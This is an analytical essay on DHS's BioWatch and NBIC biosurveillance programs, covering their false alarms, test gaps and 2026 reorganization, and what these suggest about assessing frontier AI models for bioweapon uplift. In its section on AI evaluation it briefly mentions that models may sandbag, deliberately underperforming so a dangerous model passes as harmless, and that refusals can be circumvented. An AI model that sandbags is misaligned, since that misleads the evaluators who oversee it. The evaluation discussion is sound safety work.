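# BioWatch, the National Biosurveillance Integration Center and what they show about DHS's ability to assess frontier AI models

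## How BioWatch and the integration center work, and what assessing an AI model involves

BioWatch is a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) program that has sampled the air of large U.S. cities since 2003 for genetic traces of a few dangerous pathogens. A smaller DHS unit, the National Biosurveillance Integration Center (NBIC), collects disease information from other federal agencies and searches it for early signs of an outbreak or an attack. Auditors have criticized both for most of the past two decades.

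Governments now want to know whether frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available, could help somebody make a biological weapon. DHS's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD Office), which used to run both BioWatch and NBIC, wrote a report on AI and weapons in 2024. Whether the department's poor record at detecting biological threats tells us if it can judge a dangerous AI model depends on how much the two kinds of work have in common, which is hard to see without knowing what each involves in practice.

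### Why DHS built BioWatch

In the autumn of 2001, mailed letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people, five of whom died, according to *Biosurveillance* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress. President George W. Bush announced BioWatch in his State of the Union address in January 2003, and within 80 days DHS had air collectors in 20 metropolitan areas, using equipment adapted from other air-monitoring programs. In 2005 DHS expanded the program to ten more areas and added indoor monitoring in three high-threat areas and spare capacity for large public events. This version, Generation-2 or Gen-2, is still the deployed system. DHS spent years on an automatic successor, Generation-3, and cancelled it in April 2014.

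The letters explain the urgency behind BioWatch better than its design, since they infected people through the mail, whereas DHS built BioWatch to detect an aerosol, a cloud of fine particles released into the air. Early warning matters because people who breathe in a pathogen feel nothing at first and then have symptoms that resemble flu. Doctors may therefore need days or weeks to recognize an attack, and medicine works best before then. In its fact sheet *BioWatch* (2026), DHS estimates that early warning could reduce casualties by a third and deaths by perhaps half. It attributes the estimate to studies that it does not name, and any such figure assumes that the system detects the release and that health officials then get medicine to people in time. GAO similarly noted that the benefits of faster detectors depend on the speed of the response, which is largely outside DHS's control.

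### One filter, from collector to conference call

A Gen-2 collector is a vacuum pump that draws air through a filter. State and local agencies operate about 600 of them with federal money. Every day of the year, a field operator drives to each collector, replaces the exposed filter with a clean one, records the handover and takes the sample to a public health laboratory. The work is manual, and the requirements for field staff in DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* funding notice include a valid driver's license and the ability to lift fifty pounds.

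At the laboratory, technicians wash the particles off the filter into a liquid and extract any DNA. They then run a polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA repeatedly. Each cycle can double the number of copies, so thirty cycles can turn one strand into about a billion, enough to measure. Each PCR test, or assay, targets a genetic sequence typical of one organism.

Laboratories test the filters in two rounds. In the screening round, they run one assay for each target pathogen, and most filters go no further. If an assay is positive, the laboratory moves to verification and runs several more assays for different parts of the same organism's genome. If those are also positive, the laboratory declares a BioWatch Actionable Result (BAR).

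GAO and DHS describe the time all this takes in ways that look contradictory.

| Stage | GAO, 2015 | DHS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Air sampling | up to 24 hours | outside the count |
| Retrieval and transport | up to 4 hours | 2 to 4 hours |
| Laboratory analysis | up to 8 hours | 6 to 8 hours |
| Total | 12 to 36 hours | 8 to 12 hours |

Most of the gap arises because GAO starts timing when the collector first captures the pathogen, which may be early in a sampling period of up to 24 hours, while DHS starts when the operator picks up the filter. GAO's measure is the relevant one for somebody who has inhaled the agent. In the worst case, the filter sits in the machine for over half of the total time, which is why DHS describes more frequent collection as the easiest way to shorten the delay. More collections would require more drivers and more laboratory shifts.

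After a BAR, the laboratory notifies the DHS National Operations Center, which alerts the BioWatch program office, and the city activates its response plan. Local and federal officials then join pre-arranged calls to share what they know. In each area, an advisory committee or similar group that includes public health officials and first responders works with the program office to decide whether the result points to a danger and what to do about it. Officials hold these calls because the laboratory can establish only that genetic material from a target organism was on a filter, not how it got there.

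### Sensitivity, specificity and the meaning of an alarm

Two measures describe how well any alarm works. Sensitivity is the share of real attacks it detects, and specificity is the share of attack-free cases in which it does not go off. A designer can usually increase one by giving up some of the other, since a test that reacts to fainter traces will also react to more things that are not attacks.

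Engineers often use "false alarm" more narrowly. GAO defines a detector's specificity as the probability of a negative result when the pathogen is absent. Some of BioWatch's target organisms live naturally in parts of the United States. If one drifts onto a filter and the assay detects it, the result is correct by the narrow definition because the organism was there. For the officials on the call, it is still a false alarm because there was no attack. This section uses "false alarm" as the officials do, to mean an actionable result that did not come from an attack. GAO counted 149 actionable results from 2003 through 2014, none of which came from an attack or a public health threat.

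Officials confer before they act because even an accurate system can produce far more false alarms than real detections. DHS analyzes about 235,000 filter samples a year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the system wrongly flagged one in 10,000 filters that had no attack behind them. It would produce about 24 false alarms a year, or some 470 over twenty years. Suppose also that one real attack took place in those twenty years and that the system caught it. Without other information, the odds that any given actionable result was the attack would be roughly one in 470. Several positive filters on the same day, or unusual illness in local hospitals, would raise those odds a great deal. Any detector of a very rare event has this problem, however good it is, and improving the laboratory helps only by reducing false alarms.

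Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody can release a live pathogen over a city as a test. Testers instead use simulants, which are harmless or killed organisms that stand in for the real ones, and computer models of hypothetical attacks. They also have to specify which level of the system they are testing. GAO distinguishes three: a single component, such as the filter or the assay; a complete detector, made up of one collector plus the laboratory work; and the whole network across a city. A good result at one level does not guarantee a good result at the next, because a network's performance depends on its layout and the weather as well as on its parts.

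### NBIC and the 2007 law

Congress established NBIC in statute through the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act of 2007 to help the federal government identify, characterize, locate and track a "biological event of national concern." Such an event can be a terrorist attack with a biological agent or a natural outbreak that could become a national epidemic. NBIC's analysts are supposed to combine data on human health, animals, plants, food and the environment, from the United States and abroad, and to send alerts to participating agencies. Unlike BioWatch, NBIC has no collectors and runs no assays.

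An agency joins NBIC by signing a memorandum of understanding, at the discretion of its own head, so much depends on goodwill. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), for instance, follows human disease with its own experts and data. NBIC can add something only if it sees a connection across fields that the CDC would miss, or sees it sooner. Congress had in mind patterns such as an illness in livestock followed by unusual cases at a nearby clinic.

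BioWatch and NBIC therefore fail in different ways. A BioWatch laboratory tests a physical sample against a fixed list of organisms and gets a positive or negative result. NBIC's staff use other people's reports to judge threats that nobody has listed in advance, and they cannot easily count what they missed. NBIC's sensitivity would be the share of outbreaks it warned of, but there is no set of 235,000 comparable cases from which to calculate it. The better evidence comes from the partner agencies that use its products, and audits of NBIC have drawn heavily on what those agencies said about them.

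### Who runs the programs in late 2026

In a May 19 blog post, *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, Coyle (2026) reported that the CWMD Office "no longer exists" and that DHS had dispersed its functions, money and staff. The legislative record supports most of this.

Since fiscal year 2007, Congress's annual spending acts have barred DHS from using its general power to reorganize itself without explicit permission. According to Painter (2026), in the Congressional Research Service report *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations*, the Trump administration asked for an exception for 2026 that would let it dismantle the CWMD Office completely. Congress granted the exception in section 513 of *Public Law 119–86* (2026), which became law on April 30. The section allows DHS to move the office's functions elsewhere in the department, provided that the moves follow a table in the statement accompanying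 the act.

That table is in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*. It divides about $375 million among seven parts of DHS. NBIC goes to the Office of the Secretary with about $24 million. The largest share, about $217 million, goes to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and includes about $84 million for a "Biological Support Program." The table doesn't list BioWatch by name, but the $84 million is close to the program's annual cost, and in July DHS confirmed the program's move to FEMA. In its grant notice, DHS places BioWatch in a directorate within FEMA's Office of Resilience.

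Section 513 permits DHS to empty the office but leaves in force the separate statute that created it and put an assistant secretary at its head, so Coyle's statement that it "no longer exists" needs qualifying. Coyle argues that Congress needs to rewrite that statute, and he expects the work to carry less weight in the department under a civil servant. The Senate Appropriations Committee's text directs the Secretary to appoint a senior career-level coordinator for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. It also requires a briefing within 90 days of enactment on how DHS will avoid losing any of the office's former functions.

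FEMA is the fourth part of DHS to run BioWatch, after the Science and Technology Directorate (the department's research and testing arm), the Office of Health Affairs and the CWMD Office. The CWMD Office's risk assessment work moved to the Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans. So DHS no longer keeps its biological detectors, biological risk analysts and disease-information center in one office. This makes the department's competence with AI harder to judge, because the staff who ran the old programs and wrote the 2024 report no longer belong to a single organization whose performance one could follow.

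The program has changed much less. DHS puts its cost at about $89 million a year, up from nearly $87 million in 2015, so its budget has not kept up with inflation. It covers more than 30 metropolitan areas in 22 states, home to over 113 million people. The annual cost works out to about $380 per filter, including training, exercises and special events.

DHS offered local agencies two rounds of BioWatch grants this year. The first, *Homeland Security BioWatch Program* (2026), was open from April 16 to May 6 under a CWMD Office number and offered $10 million for an expected 20 awards in listed areas. The second came through FEMA, with applications due on July 30, and offered $35 million for up to 40 awards. Its planned performance period runs to July 2031, a long commitment to a system that relies on hand-carried filters. FEMA will judge recipients on measures that include how much of the time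 the collectors run, whether operators have been trained and whether samples arrive on schedule. These are sensible checks on a field crew, but they don't measure how likely BioWatch is to detect an attack, which DHS has to assess by other means.

### How evaluators assess an AI model for biological risk

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or help a person do. No procedure for evaluating biological risk is as standardized as a PCR protocol, but a complete assessment requires five tasks, and weakness in any one can make the others unreliable.

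Assessing an AI model begins with defining the threat, because "Could this model help with a biological weapon?" is too vague to test. Evaluators have to decide whose abilities worry them, for example a person with no laboratory training or a funded team of microbiologists, and which part of the work such people currently find difficult. The choice determines the test. Exam questions in virology may give some indication of a model's usefulness to a student who needs facts, but they indicate very little about whether it can help someone whose experiment keeps failing for reasons that no textbook covers. DHS made a comparable choice for BioWatch when it decided which organisms the laboratories would look for.

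Evaluators then have to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, but a model that refuses may still have the ability, and someone who gets around the safeguards could use it. Evaluators therefore try to obtain a version without those safeguards. They also write careful prompts, allow many attempts, and connect the model to search engines and scientific software. Some give it further training on the task. Even then, the score is a lower bound, since a more skillful user might get more out of the same model. A model might also deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Poor elicitation makes the assessment less sensitive, because a dangerous model can pass as harmless.

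The third task is to measure uplift, which means how much better people do a task with the model than with the other tools they already have. In its simplest form:

uplift = (success rate with the model and other tools) − (success rate with the other tools alone)

The cleanest way to estimate this is a randomized trial. Evaluators randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model, give both groups the same task and time limit, and compare the results. Having volunteers make a pathogen would be unethical, so the task is a harmless substitute that requires similar skills. BioWatch's testers are likewise limited to simulants, and in both cases someone has to argue that success with the substitute predicts success with the real thing.

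Such trials need many volunteers. If one volunteer in ten succeeds with ordinary tools and two in ten succeed with the model, evaluators need about 200 volunteers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With 50 in each group, the chance falls to about 30 percent. A small trial that finds "no significant uplift" may therefore have missed a doubling of the success rate.

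The baseline is open to dispute as well. If people succeed 10 percent of the time with a search engine, 18 percent with last year's AI models and 20 percent with a new one, the new model adds ten points over the search engine but only two over what the public can already use. A developer deciding whether a single release makes matters worse would naturally use the second figure. But a government that looked only at that figure could approve a long series of models, each adding a point or two, without noticing how much the success rate had risen overall.

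Somebody must also set a threshold, the level of ability or uplift at which the model counts as dangerous. This should happen before the results come in, because otherwise the people reading them can always find a reason to call a score tolerable. A stricter threshold lets fewer dangerous models through but holds back more useful models that would have done no harm. GAO found in 2015 that DHS had commissioned tests of BioWatch's Gen-2 system without first writing the performance requirements needed to interpret them. With 235,000 filters a year, DHS can learn BioWatch's false-alarm rate from experience. Far too few frontier models appear each year for AI evaluators to do the same, so they have to defend a threshold by argument and analogy.

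The last step is to act on the result. A developer can release the model, add safeguards, restrict it to vetted users or withhold it. An assessment has little value if nobody has settled beforehand which result leads to which step, who decides, and how fast. BioWatch cities have written plans for this, and officials rehearse them. A government body that tests AI models needs either the legal power to impose a consequence or a developer willing to accept one. The main federal tester is currently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is in the Department of Commerce, not DHS. Timing matters more when a company publishes a model's weights, the numerical values that make the model work. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights if a warning comes later, because anybody can keep a copy.

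## BioWatch alarms in the field

BioWatch laboratories declared 160 actionable results from more than 2 million samples between 2003 and 2016, and officials have traced none of them to an attack. Michael Walter, then the program's manager, gave these totals in a talk that appears in the National Academies' *Enhancing BioWatch Capabilities Through Technology and Collaboration* (2017). GAO had counted 149 actionable results through the end of 2014.

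| Period | Actionable results |
|---|---|
| 2003–2006 | 40 |
| 2007–2010 | 90 |
| 2011–2012 | 19 |
| 2013–2014 | 0 |
| 2015–2016 | about 11 |

The year with the most alarms was 2007, with 31. More recent totals are hard to find. DHS's 2026 fact sheet gives the yearly number of filters, trainings and exercises but not the number of alarms.

Other published counts are lower. *The biodefender that cries wolf* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2012) reported that federal agencies had documented 56 false alarms through 2008, while GAO's yearly table gives 87. *Homeland Security faulted for BioWatch biological defense system*, also in the *Los Angeles Times*, reported that GAO's 2012 audit confirmed "more than 100." That summer, DHS's chief medical officer, Alexander Garza, put the number at 37 in 7 million tests. Nobody seems to have reconciled these figures, but they may differ partly because some count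 results and others count incidents. The program declares a separate result for each collector, so a gust of dust that reaches three collectors can produce three results but would count as one incident.

### What officials decided

Most of these alarms were secret until the *Los Angeles Times* published an investigation by David Willman in July 2012. Willman interviewed health officials and used confidential test results. Members of Congress then asked GAO for the audit it published in 2015.

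The earliest alarms he described came from Houston. Over three days in October 2003, three collectors there picked up what the laboratory identified as the tularemia bacterium. Tularemia, or rabbit fever, can kill but responds well to prompt antibiotics, and about 200 Americans a year catch it naturally. Mary desVignes-Kendrick, the city's health director, wanted to ask hospitals whether doctors might be mistaking cases for flu, but DHS told her not to reveal what she was looking for. After a week without patients, officials concluded the alarm was false. On the eve of the Super Bowl of February 1, 2004, a sample taken two blocks from the stadium gave the same result. DesVignes-Kendrick doubted it. She and other officials checked with the hospitals again and dismissed the alert, and the game went ahead.

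In September 2005, filters from collectors on and near the National Mall in Washington showed signs of the bacterium that causes tularemia, after a weekend when tens of thousands of people had gathered for a book festival and an antiwar protest. For days, White House and DHS officials debated whether to do nothing or to quarantine the Mall and urge visitors to see a doctor. Fearing a panic, they decided not to warn local doctors while they waited for more tests. Six days after the first results, CDC scientists began alerting hospitals anyway. Nobody fell ill. DHS later explained that the laboratory findings had not fully met the criteria for an actionable result. But *BioWatch and Public Health Surveillance* (2011), by a committee of the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, points out that city officials learned of the detection four to five days late, and from the CDC instead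 of DHS. If the bacterium had come from an attack, many visitors would have left town before any doctor knew to look for it.

Much less is public about the alarm tied to the 2006 National League baseball playoffs. The *Los Angeles Times* lists the playoffs among the events that a false alarm threatened to disrupt but doesn't name the city or the organism. Its 2015 article, *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can't be counted on, government watchdog finds*, adds only that health authorities disregarded the alert.

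Two alerts followed in 2008. In February, air from the first half of the Super Bowl in Arizona tested positive for anthrax. The National Guard rushed genetic material to the state laboratory, and officials learned on a 2 a.m. conference call that the result was another false alarm. In August, on the last day of the Democratic National Convention in Denver, a sample from a collector that the Secret Service had installed near the arena tested positive for tularemia. Barack Obama was due to speak to a crowd of 80,000 hours later. Chris Lindley, who led Colorado's response, convened scores of officials from the state, several federal agencies and the White House.

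Colorado's officials doubted the result for several reasons. None of the state's own collectors had tested positive, and hospitals reported no unusual infections. The Secret Service had put its collector beside a busy area full of satellite trucks, where traffic could stir up dust, and squirrels, which can carry tularemia, lived in a tree 12 yards away. To avoid causing panic, state workers in ordinary clothes instead of protective suits quietly sampled soil, water and other items, and tests found no pathogen. At 3 p.m., six hours after the first call, Lindley told the other agencies that Colorado was closing the matter. He said nobody on the federal side had been willing to endorse the plan.

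These reasons are not equally good. Quiet hospitals on the first day mean little, because BioWatch exists to give warning before people develop symptoms, and the hospitals would also have been quiet at 3 p.m. after a real attack on Denver that morning. Houston's week without patients in 2003 was much better evidence, although by then treatment would have come late for anybody infected. Denver's negative samples deserve some weight, but the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council warned that federal agencies had used unvalidated sampling methods after the 2001 anthrax letters, which left little confidence in their results. Experience probably mattered most, because Colorado's chief medical officer, Ned Calonge, had been through a false alarm for another bacterium a couple of years before and had little faith in the system.

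Stephen Reeves, the retired Army general who first deployed BioWatch, told the *Los Angeles Times* (2019) that soldiers can live with an occasional false alarm but the public can't. Soldiers put on masks and, if nothing is wrong, take them off again. The Pentagon still works more or less this way. In June 2026, a malfunctioning anthrax sensor, unconnected to BioWatch, led it to shut several floors until further tests found no hazard, by early afternoon (Britzky, Brown and colleagues, 2026, *Pentagon locked down and partially evacuated due to a false alarm*). A mayor who closes an airport can't reverse the decision as easily. As of 2012, no state or local official had ever ordered an evacuation or handed out medicine because of a BioWatch result.

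### The relatives of the tularemia bacterium

All 149 results in GAO's count came from tests for either *Brucella*, which mainly infects cattle, or *Francisella tularensis*, which causes tularemia. The count therefore excludes the Arizona anthrax alert, and it also excludes the Washington alert, which didn't meet the criteria. As a result, it understates how often BioWatch prompted calls among officials. Most of the 149 results involved *Francisella*, and the usual explanation is that the tests detected a related bacterium that lives in the environment and doesn't cause disease.

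If a harmless relative of a pathogen carries the stretch of DNA that an assay targets, the assay will copy it too and give the same positive result. The verification round catches the error only if the relative differs in the other stretches that it targets.

It is debatable whether DHS should have expected this. Experts told GAO that scientists had no reason, before BioWatch, to measure how common these relatives were. But according to the *Los Angeles Times*, a Pentagon working group had been trying to establish how often certain germs occur in nature, so that a detector could tell an attack from the background, and the Bush administration disbanded it before it finished. During the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, an airport sample tested positive for anthrax four times before a final round came back negative. The next year JASON, a panel of scientists who advised the Defense Department,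 expressed surprise that nobody had formally studied the incident, and it called a nationwide deployment unrealistic. So DHS may not have known about *Francisella*'s relatives in particular, but the government had good reason to look into possible false alarms before it put collectors in 20 metropolitan areas.

The program changed its tests several times after that. In March 2008 it stopped testing for *Brucella* because the CDC had moved the organism to a lower threat category, which also removed one source of alarms. In August 2011 it adopted a stricter cutoff for a positive, requiring the signal to appear within fewer PCR cycles. Lowering the limit by three cycles means a filter needs about eight times as much DNA to count as positive. This excludes faint traces of a related organism, but it would also miss faint traces of a weapon. Between November 2011 and December 2012 the program also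 brought in new screening assays from the Defense Department, which looked for different stretches of DNA. In December 2012 it added assays designed to separate the disease-causing species of *Francisella* from the others.

Alarms fell from 23 in 2010 to 14, then 5, then none for two years. The timing fits the changes, but GAO didn't test the connection and noted that the yearly number had swung widely before, with no explanation. The 11 or so later results are another reason for caution. The National Academies had warned in 2015 that no permanent cure exists, because bacteria evolve and scientists keep finding new relatives. Tom Slezak, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory scientist who helped build BioWatch's predecessor, similarly said at a later workshop, covered in the National Academies' *Strategies for Effective Improvements to the BioWatch System* (2018), that a DNA sequence that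 looks unique to a pathogen can turn out not to be as scientists sequence more organisms, so somebody has to keep checking it.

### Were they false positives?

DHS officials have long denied that BioWatch produces false alarms. In February 2004, after the Houston alarms, Charles McQueary, the undersecretary for science and technology, told a House subcommittee that BioWatch had not yet had a false alarm. He later said he believed the bacterium really had been in Houston's air. Garza made the same argument in a 2012 blog post, quoted in the CIDRAP News article *Public health officials respond to critique of BioWatch* (2012). He compared BioWatch to a smoke detector, which goes off for burnt toast as well as for a house fire. Walter said BioWatch had no false positives through 2016.

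DHS has a case for its claim if the test is meant to find DNA that matches the assay, since the published criticism is mostly about what the matching DNA meant, not about laboratory mistakes. If the test is meant to find the tularemia bacterium, the claim fails for most of the alarms, because a harmless relative is a different organism. GAO defines specificity by whether the threat agent was present, and by that standard these were errors. The comparison with burnt toast, which makes real smoke, works better for a natural *Brucella* detection, or for any alarm where the real tularemia bacterium had drifted in from the soil, than for a harmless relative. In Houston, the source could have been the tularemia bacterium or a harmless relative. Researchers later reported such relatives in the area, but nobody has settled what was on those filters.

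The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council committee preferred an operational standard and called all of the alarms "BAR false positives" because none came from an attack. DHS staff have sometimes reasoned the same way. Jeffrey Stiefel, then the BioWatch administrator, said in 2005 that if he told a city it had a biological event and it didn't, the city would stop trusting the system, which would make it useless.

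DHS handled the alarms better than it described them. When Garza wrote his post, the program had already tightened its cutoff and was replacing its assays, so its scientists were treating the alarms as a problem to fix. But under the definition of a false positive that DHS used in public, even a test that confused *Francisella* with its relatives every week would have had none. An outsider would therefore have learned very little from a count of zero about how far to trust the department's technical assurances, whether about air filters or AI models.

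In every episode with a detailed public account, officials investigated. They called hospitals, took samples or argued for days, which is roughly what an actionable result is supposed to make them do. Critics nevertheless say that officials have learned to ignore the alerts and that the alerts have therefore failed. Calonge called BioWatch "a colossal waste of money." But Paul Biedrzycki, who directed disease control in Milwaukee, told CIDRAP News that the detections had exposed gaps and improved the response plans. David Persse, Houston's public health authority, called his experience with the program "mostly positive." (The University of Minnesota center that publishes CIDRAP News has produced training material for BioWatch, as the article discloses.) St. Charles County in Missouri voted in July 2026 to join the program, but DHS will pay the whole cost, so the vote doesn't show much about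 what the county would pay for the warning.

The critics have a stronger case about treatment. In November 2011, CDC officials told White House aides that they would not rush medicine to a city unless follow-up sampling confirmed the alarm. Some local officials told the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council committee that they would probably wait for patients. Persse estimated that BioWatch might give Houston about three days before victims of an anthrax attack reached emergency rooms. The committee expected follow-up data to take one to two days, so the CDC's condition could use up a third to two thirds of that time, and waiting for patients would use up all of it. Federal officials also dropped plans to extend BioWatch to airports because they feared that false alarms would empty terminals and ground flights. Officials kept investigating new alarms despite the false ones,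 but the false alarms made them less likely to act in time after a real attack.

### How likely is an alarm to be real?

An official who doubts a BioWatch result is making a judgment about probability, which a made-up example can illustrate. Suppose that a system produces 10 false alarms a year, that one real attack happens every ten years, and that the system detects 80 percent of attacks. Real alarms then arrive at a rate of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 a year, and the chance that any given alarm is real is:

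0.08 / (0.08 + 10) = 0.08 / 10.08 ≈ 0.8 percent

That is about one alarm in 126. Changing one number at a time gives the following.

| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Sensitivity of 100% | 1.0% |
| Sensitivity of 40% | 0.4% |
| 31 false alarms a year, as in 2007 | 0.3% |
| 1 false alarm a year | 7.4% |
| 1 false alarm in ten years | 44% |
| One attack a year | 7.4% |
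| One attack in a hundred years | 0.08% |

A more sensitive detector would save lives in an attack, but it wouldn't make a single alarm much more believable. Even a perfect detector would raise the probability that an alarm signals a real attack only from 0.8 to 1 percent. Cutting false alarms tenfold would raise that probability about as much as a tenfold increase in the number of attacks. On these numbers, the 2011 and 2012 changes to the tests helped the officials on the conference calls more than a more sensitive collector would have. Nobody knows the true frequency of attacks, however, and the probability is almost proportional to it. Given the same result, an official who expects an attack every year and one who expects one every century would arrive at probabilities that differ by a factor of about 90.

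A 0.8 percent chance of an attack means odds of about 125 to 1 against one, so officials would need further evidence about 125 times as likely after an attack as after a natural detection to reach even odds. Positive results from several collectors may not be that strong, because neighboring collectors can evidently pick up the same harmless organism. Houston had three positives in three days in 2003, and Washington had several around the Mall. A specific threat from an intelligence agency, or a cluster of sick people who had all been in one place, would probably be stronger evidence.

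BioWatch raised 160 alarms in 2 million samples. About 99.99 percent of the samples triggered no alarm, but none of the alarms was caused by an attack. These results can support both DHS's claim in its 2026 fact sheet that the system is "highly specific" and local officials' claim that it is unreliable.

### What the alarms leave unknown

Field results can't show how many attacks BioWatch would miss, because there have been no known attacks for it to detect. The committee of the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council described the chance of a missed detection as essential to evaluating the system and found that it lacked the data to judge it. A large attack that BioWatch missed would presumably have filled hospitals, and none did. There has therefore probably been no large attack since 2003, but that doesn't show whether BioWatch would have detected one. A small or botched release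 might have passed unnoticed.

A long run of false alarms also doesn't prove that the detector is bad. With the numbers from the example, a system that catches 80 percent of attacks would still have a 28 percent chance that none of its 160 alarms were real. For a system that catches only 5 percent, the chance would be 92 percent. That difference is too small to tell which system is in use, and if there were no attacks at all, both would have the same record.

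A lack of alarms is also hard to interpret. Citing scientists with first-hand knowledge of the problem, Willman (2012) reported in *BioWatch Technology Couldn't Detect Lethal Germs, Tests Found* that faulty parts had kept the system from detecting deadly organisms for two years. During that time, a city could not have told from the lack of alarms that anything was wrong. Even with working equipment, BioWatch would miss some attacks because its laboratories test for only a few organisms. The DHS Inspector General, in a report summarized in WaterISAC's *Biological Threat Agent Detection System Gaps Leave U.S. at Risk*, found that BioWatch covered 6 of 14 known threat agents. For the organisms it does cover, only controlled tests with simulants can measure how much of an attack the system would detect.

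## Tests of what the deployed BioWatch system can detect

By 2015 DHS had commissioned several tests of what Gen-2, the deployed BioWatch system, could detect. Its officials told GAO that Gen-2 could detect a catastrophic attack, which they defined as one large enough to make 10,000 people ill. In October 2015 GAO reported that DHS lacked reliable information about what the system could detect and could not say, with any stated degree of confidence, which attacks it would catch. GAO did not conclude that Gen-2 would miss a catastrophic attack.

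During the nearly two-year audit, GAO staff read the test reports and computer modeling that DHS had commissioned, interviewed scientists who had done the work, and visited Dugway Proving Ground, the Army site in Utah where some of the tests took place. They judged the work against standard practice in risk analysis and a 2004 National Research Council framework for testing biological detectors. To support its claim, DHS needed evidence on how small an amount of an agent one detector can find, how much would reach a detector in an attack of the stated size, and how often a city's collectors would therefore detect such an attack. GAO found partial evidence on the first point and little that connected it to the other two.

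### What the testers released

GAO identified four key tests of Gen-2. DHS also commissioned an outdoor demonstration, which is in the last row of the table.

| Tester | Part of the system | Stand-in for the pathogen | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dugway Proving Ground, 2013 | Whole detector, from collector to PCR | Killed versions of four of the five target agents | Test chamber |
| Dugway Proving Ground, 2013 | Filter wash and DNA extraction | Killed versions of four of the five target agents | Test chamber |
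| Edgewood Chemical Biological Center, 2010 | Collector and filter wash | *Bacillus globigii*, a simulant for anthrax, and synthetic particles | Test chamber |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory, several years | PCR assays | Purified or cloned DNA, and DNA from related organisms | Laboratory, no aerosol |
| Naval Surface Warfare Center, Dahlgren | Whole detector | A simulant for one agent | Outdoors |

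Dugway's test of the whole detector came closest to what DHS needed. Its purpose was to estimate the limit of detection, the lowest concentration in the air that the system finds with a given reliability. But the testers did not add the smoke, dust or exhaust that a city collector draws in, which can interfere with the analysis. They also did not check whether a sample decays on the filter over a 24-hour cycle. This would matter most for an attack just after an operator changes the filter, because the organisms would then sit in moving air for most of a day. Killed organisms may also behave differently from live ones. Dugway compared the two directly, but only in the PCR assays. (BioWatch looks for six organisms but treats two closely related ones as a single agent, so GAO counts five.)

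Dugway also measured how much material survives the filter wash and the DNA extraction, and Edgewood measured how well the collector traps particles. Losses at these steps compound. If a collector traps half of the particles, the wash recovers 40 percent of those, and the extraction recovers 30 percent of the DNA, only 6 percent of the original material reaches the assay. If technicians also lose a fifth of the sample at each of two handovers between steps, the figure falls below 4 percent, and no test of a single step would reveal that loss. An expert told GAO that such losses do occur, which is one reason the results for separate components can't simply be combined into a result for the system. Edgewood was testing candidates for Gen-3, with Gen-2 as the reference, and varied temperature and humidity in only a few combinations.

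Los Alamos tested whether the assays detect the DNA they target and ignore other DNA. To test whether they ignore other DNA, its scientists used organisms and substances from a list that an expert panel had recommended, so those results hold only for what was on the list. Relatives of the tularemia bacterium set off alarms in the field, which shows how much an organism that nobody thought to include can matter.

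The Dahlgren demonstration was the only one of the five held in open air. The testers released a simulant, and Gen-2 detected it. But they had to use a different assay from the one BioWatch uses for the real agent, and they did not systematically vary the concentration and measure it independently. The result therefore shows that the equipment can detect some amount of a simulant outdoors, but it does not establish the smallest amount it can detect. An outside expert also told GAO that the release equipment was inadequate, that better air samplers were available, and that the testers should not have worked in winds below two meters per second.

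DHS also has evidence from routine quality checks. Every day, BioWatch laboratories test samples spiked with DNA at a level that they should detect 95 percent of the time, according to the National Academies' account of a July 2016 workshop. They also test filters that carry dirt from real BioWatch sites and a dose of killed agent. By the time of the workshop, the program had analyzed more than 30,400 quality samples. These checks show whether the laboratories' performance has drifted, but they don't establish the smallest amount of agent the laboratories can detect.

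Some of these gaps were not DHS's fault, because in 2015 no chamber was both large enough for a collector and secure enough for live agents, although Dugway was building one. DHS could have closed others by testing with killed strains of related organisms, as the 2004 framework recommended. Testers can use these strains in more realistic settings than a sealed chamber. DHS officials told GAO that they had based their approach on this framework, but Dugway's test of the whole detector did not use such strains.

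### Why a test result needs a requirement

Suppose a chamber test shows that a detector reliably finds 100 organisms per cubic meter of air. Whether that is sensitive enough depends on the concentration an attack would produce at the nearest collector. If an attack that makes 10,000 people ill would produce at least 500 per cubic meter there, the detector is more than sensitive enough, but if it would produce only 20, the detector will probably miss it. A performance requirement states in advance the concentration the system must detect, so that a test can show whether the system meets it.

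Under DHS's own guidance, a program writes performance requirements first and then compares its test results with them. BioWatch officials told GAO that they had written none for Gen-2 in the 12 years since the first deployment. In its formal reply, DHS agreed to establish requirements but argued that its completed tests already supplied "baseline performance requirements" for future improvements. This is circular, because a system always meets a requirement set at whatever it achieved. GAO answered that such a baseline does not show whether BioWatch can do its job. A department would have the same problem if it set its danger threshold for an AI model at whatever the previous model had scored.

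The speed of the first deployment explains much of the omission. According to GAO, the 2011 committee of the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council concluded that the rapid deployment had left too little time for testing, validation and evaluation. At the National Academies workshop, John Fischer, who ran chemical and biological defense in DHS's Science and Technology Directorate, said that in his 31 years at the Defense Department nobody could buy even a two-dollar item without a written requirement, whereas DHS had put BioWatch in the field within three months. Since then, he said, constant demands from Congress had left the program no time to consider how to measure its performance. He expected a requirements document within a year. His account is fair for 2003, but it explains less well why the document was still missing in 2016.

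### From one detector to a whole city

None of the four key tests covered a network of collectors. BioWatch has about 600 collectors in some 30 areas, an average of 20 per area, and a cloud can pass between them. Michael Walter, the program's manager, told the trade publication DomPrep in 2014 that "if a plume misses a detector, then we won't see it."

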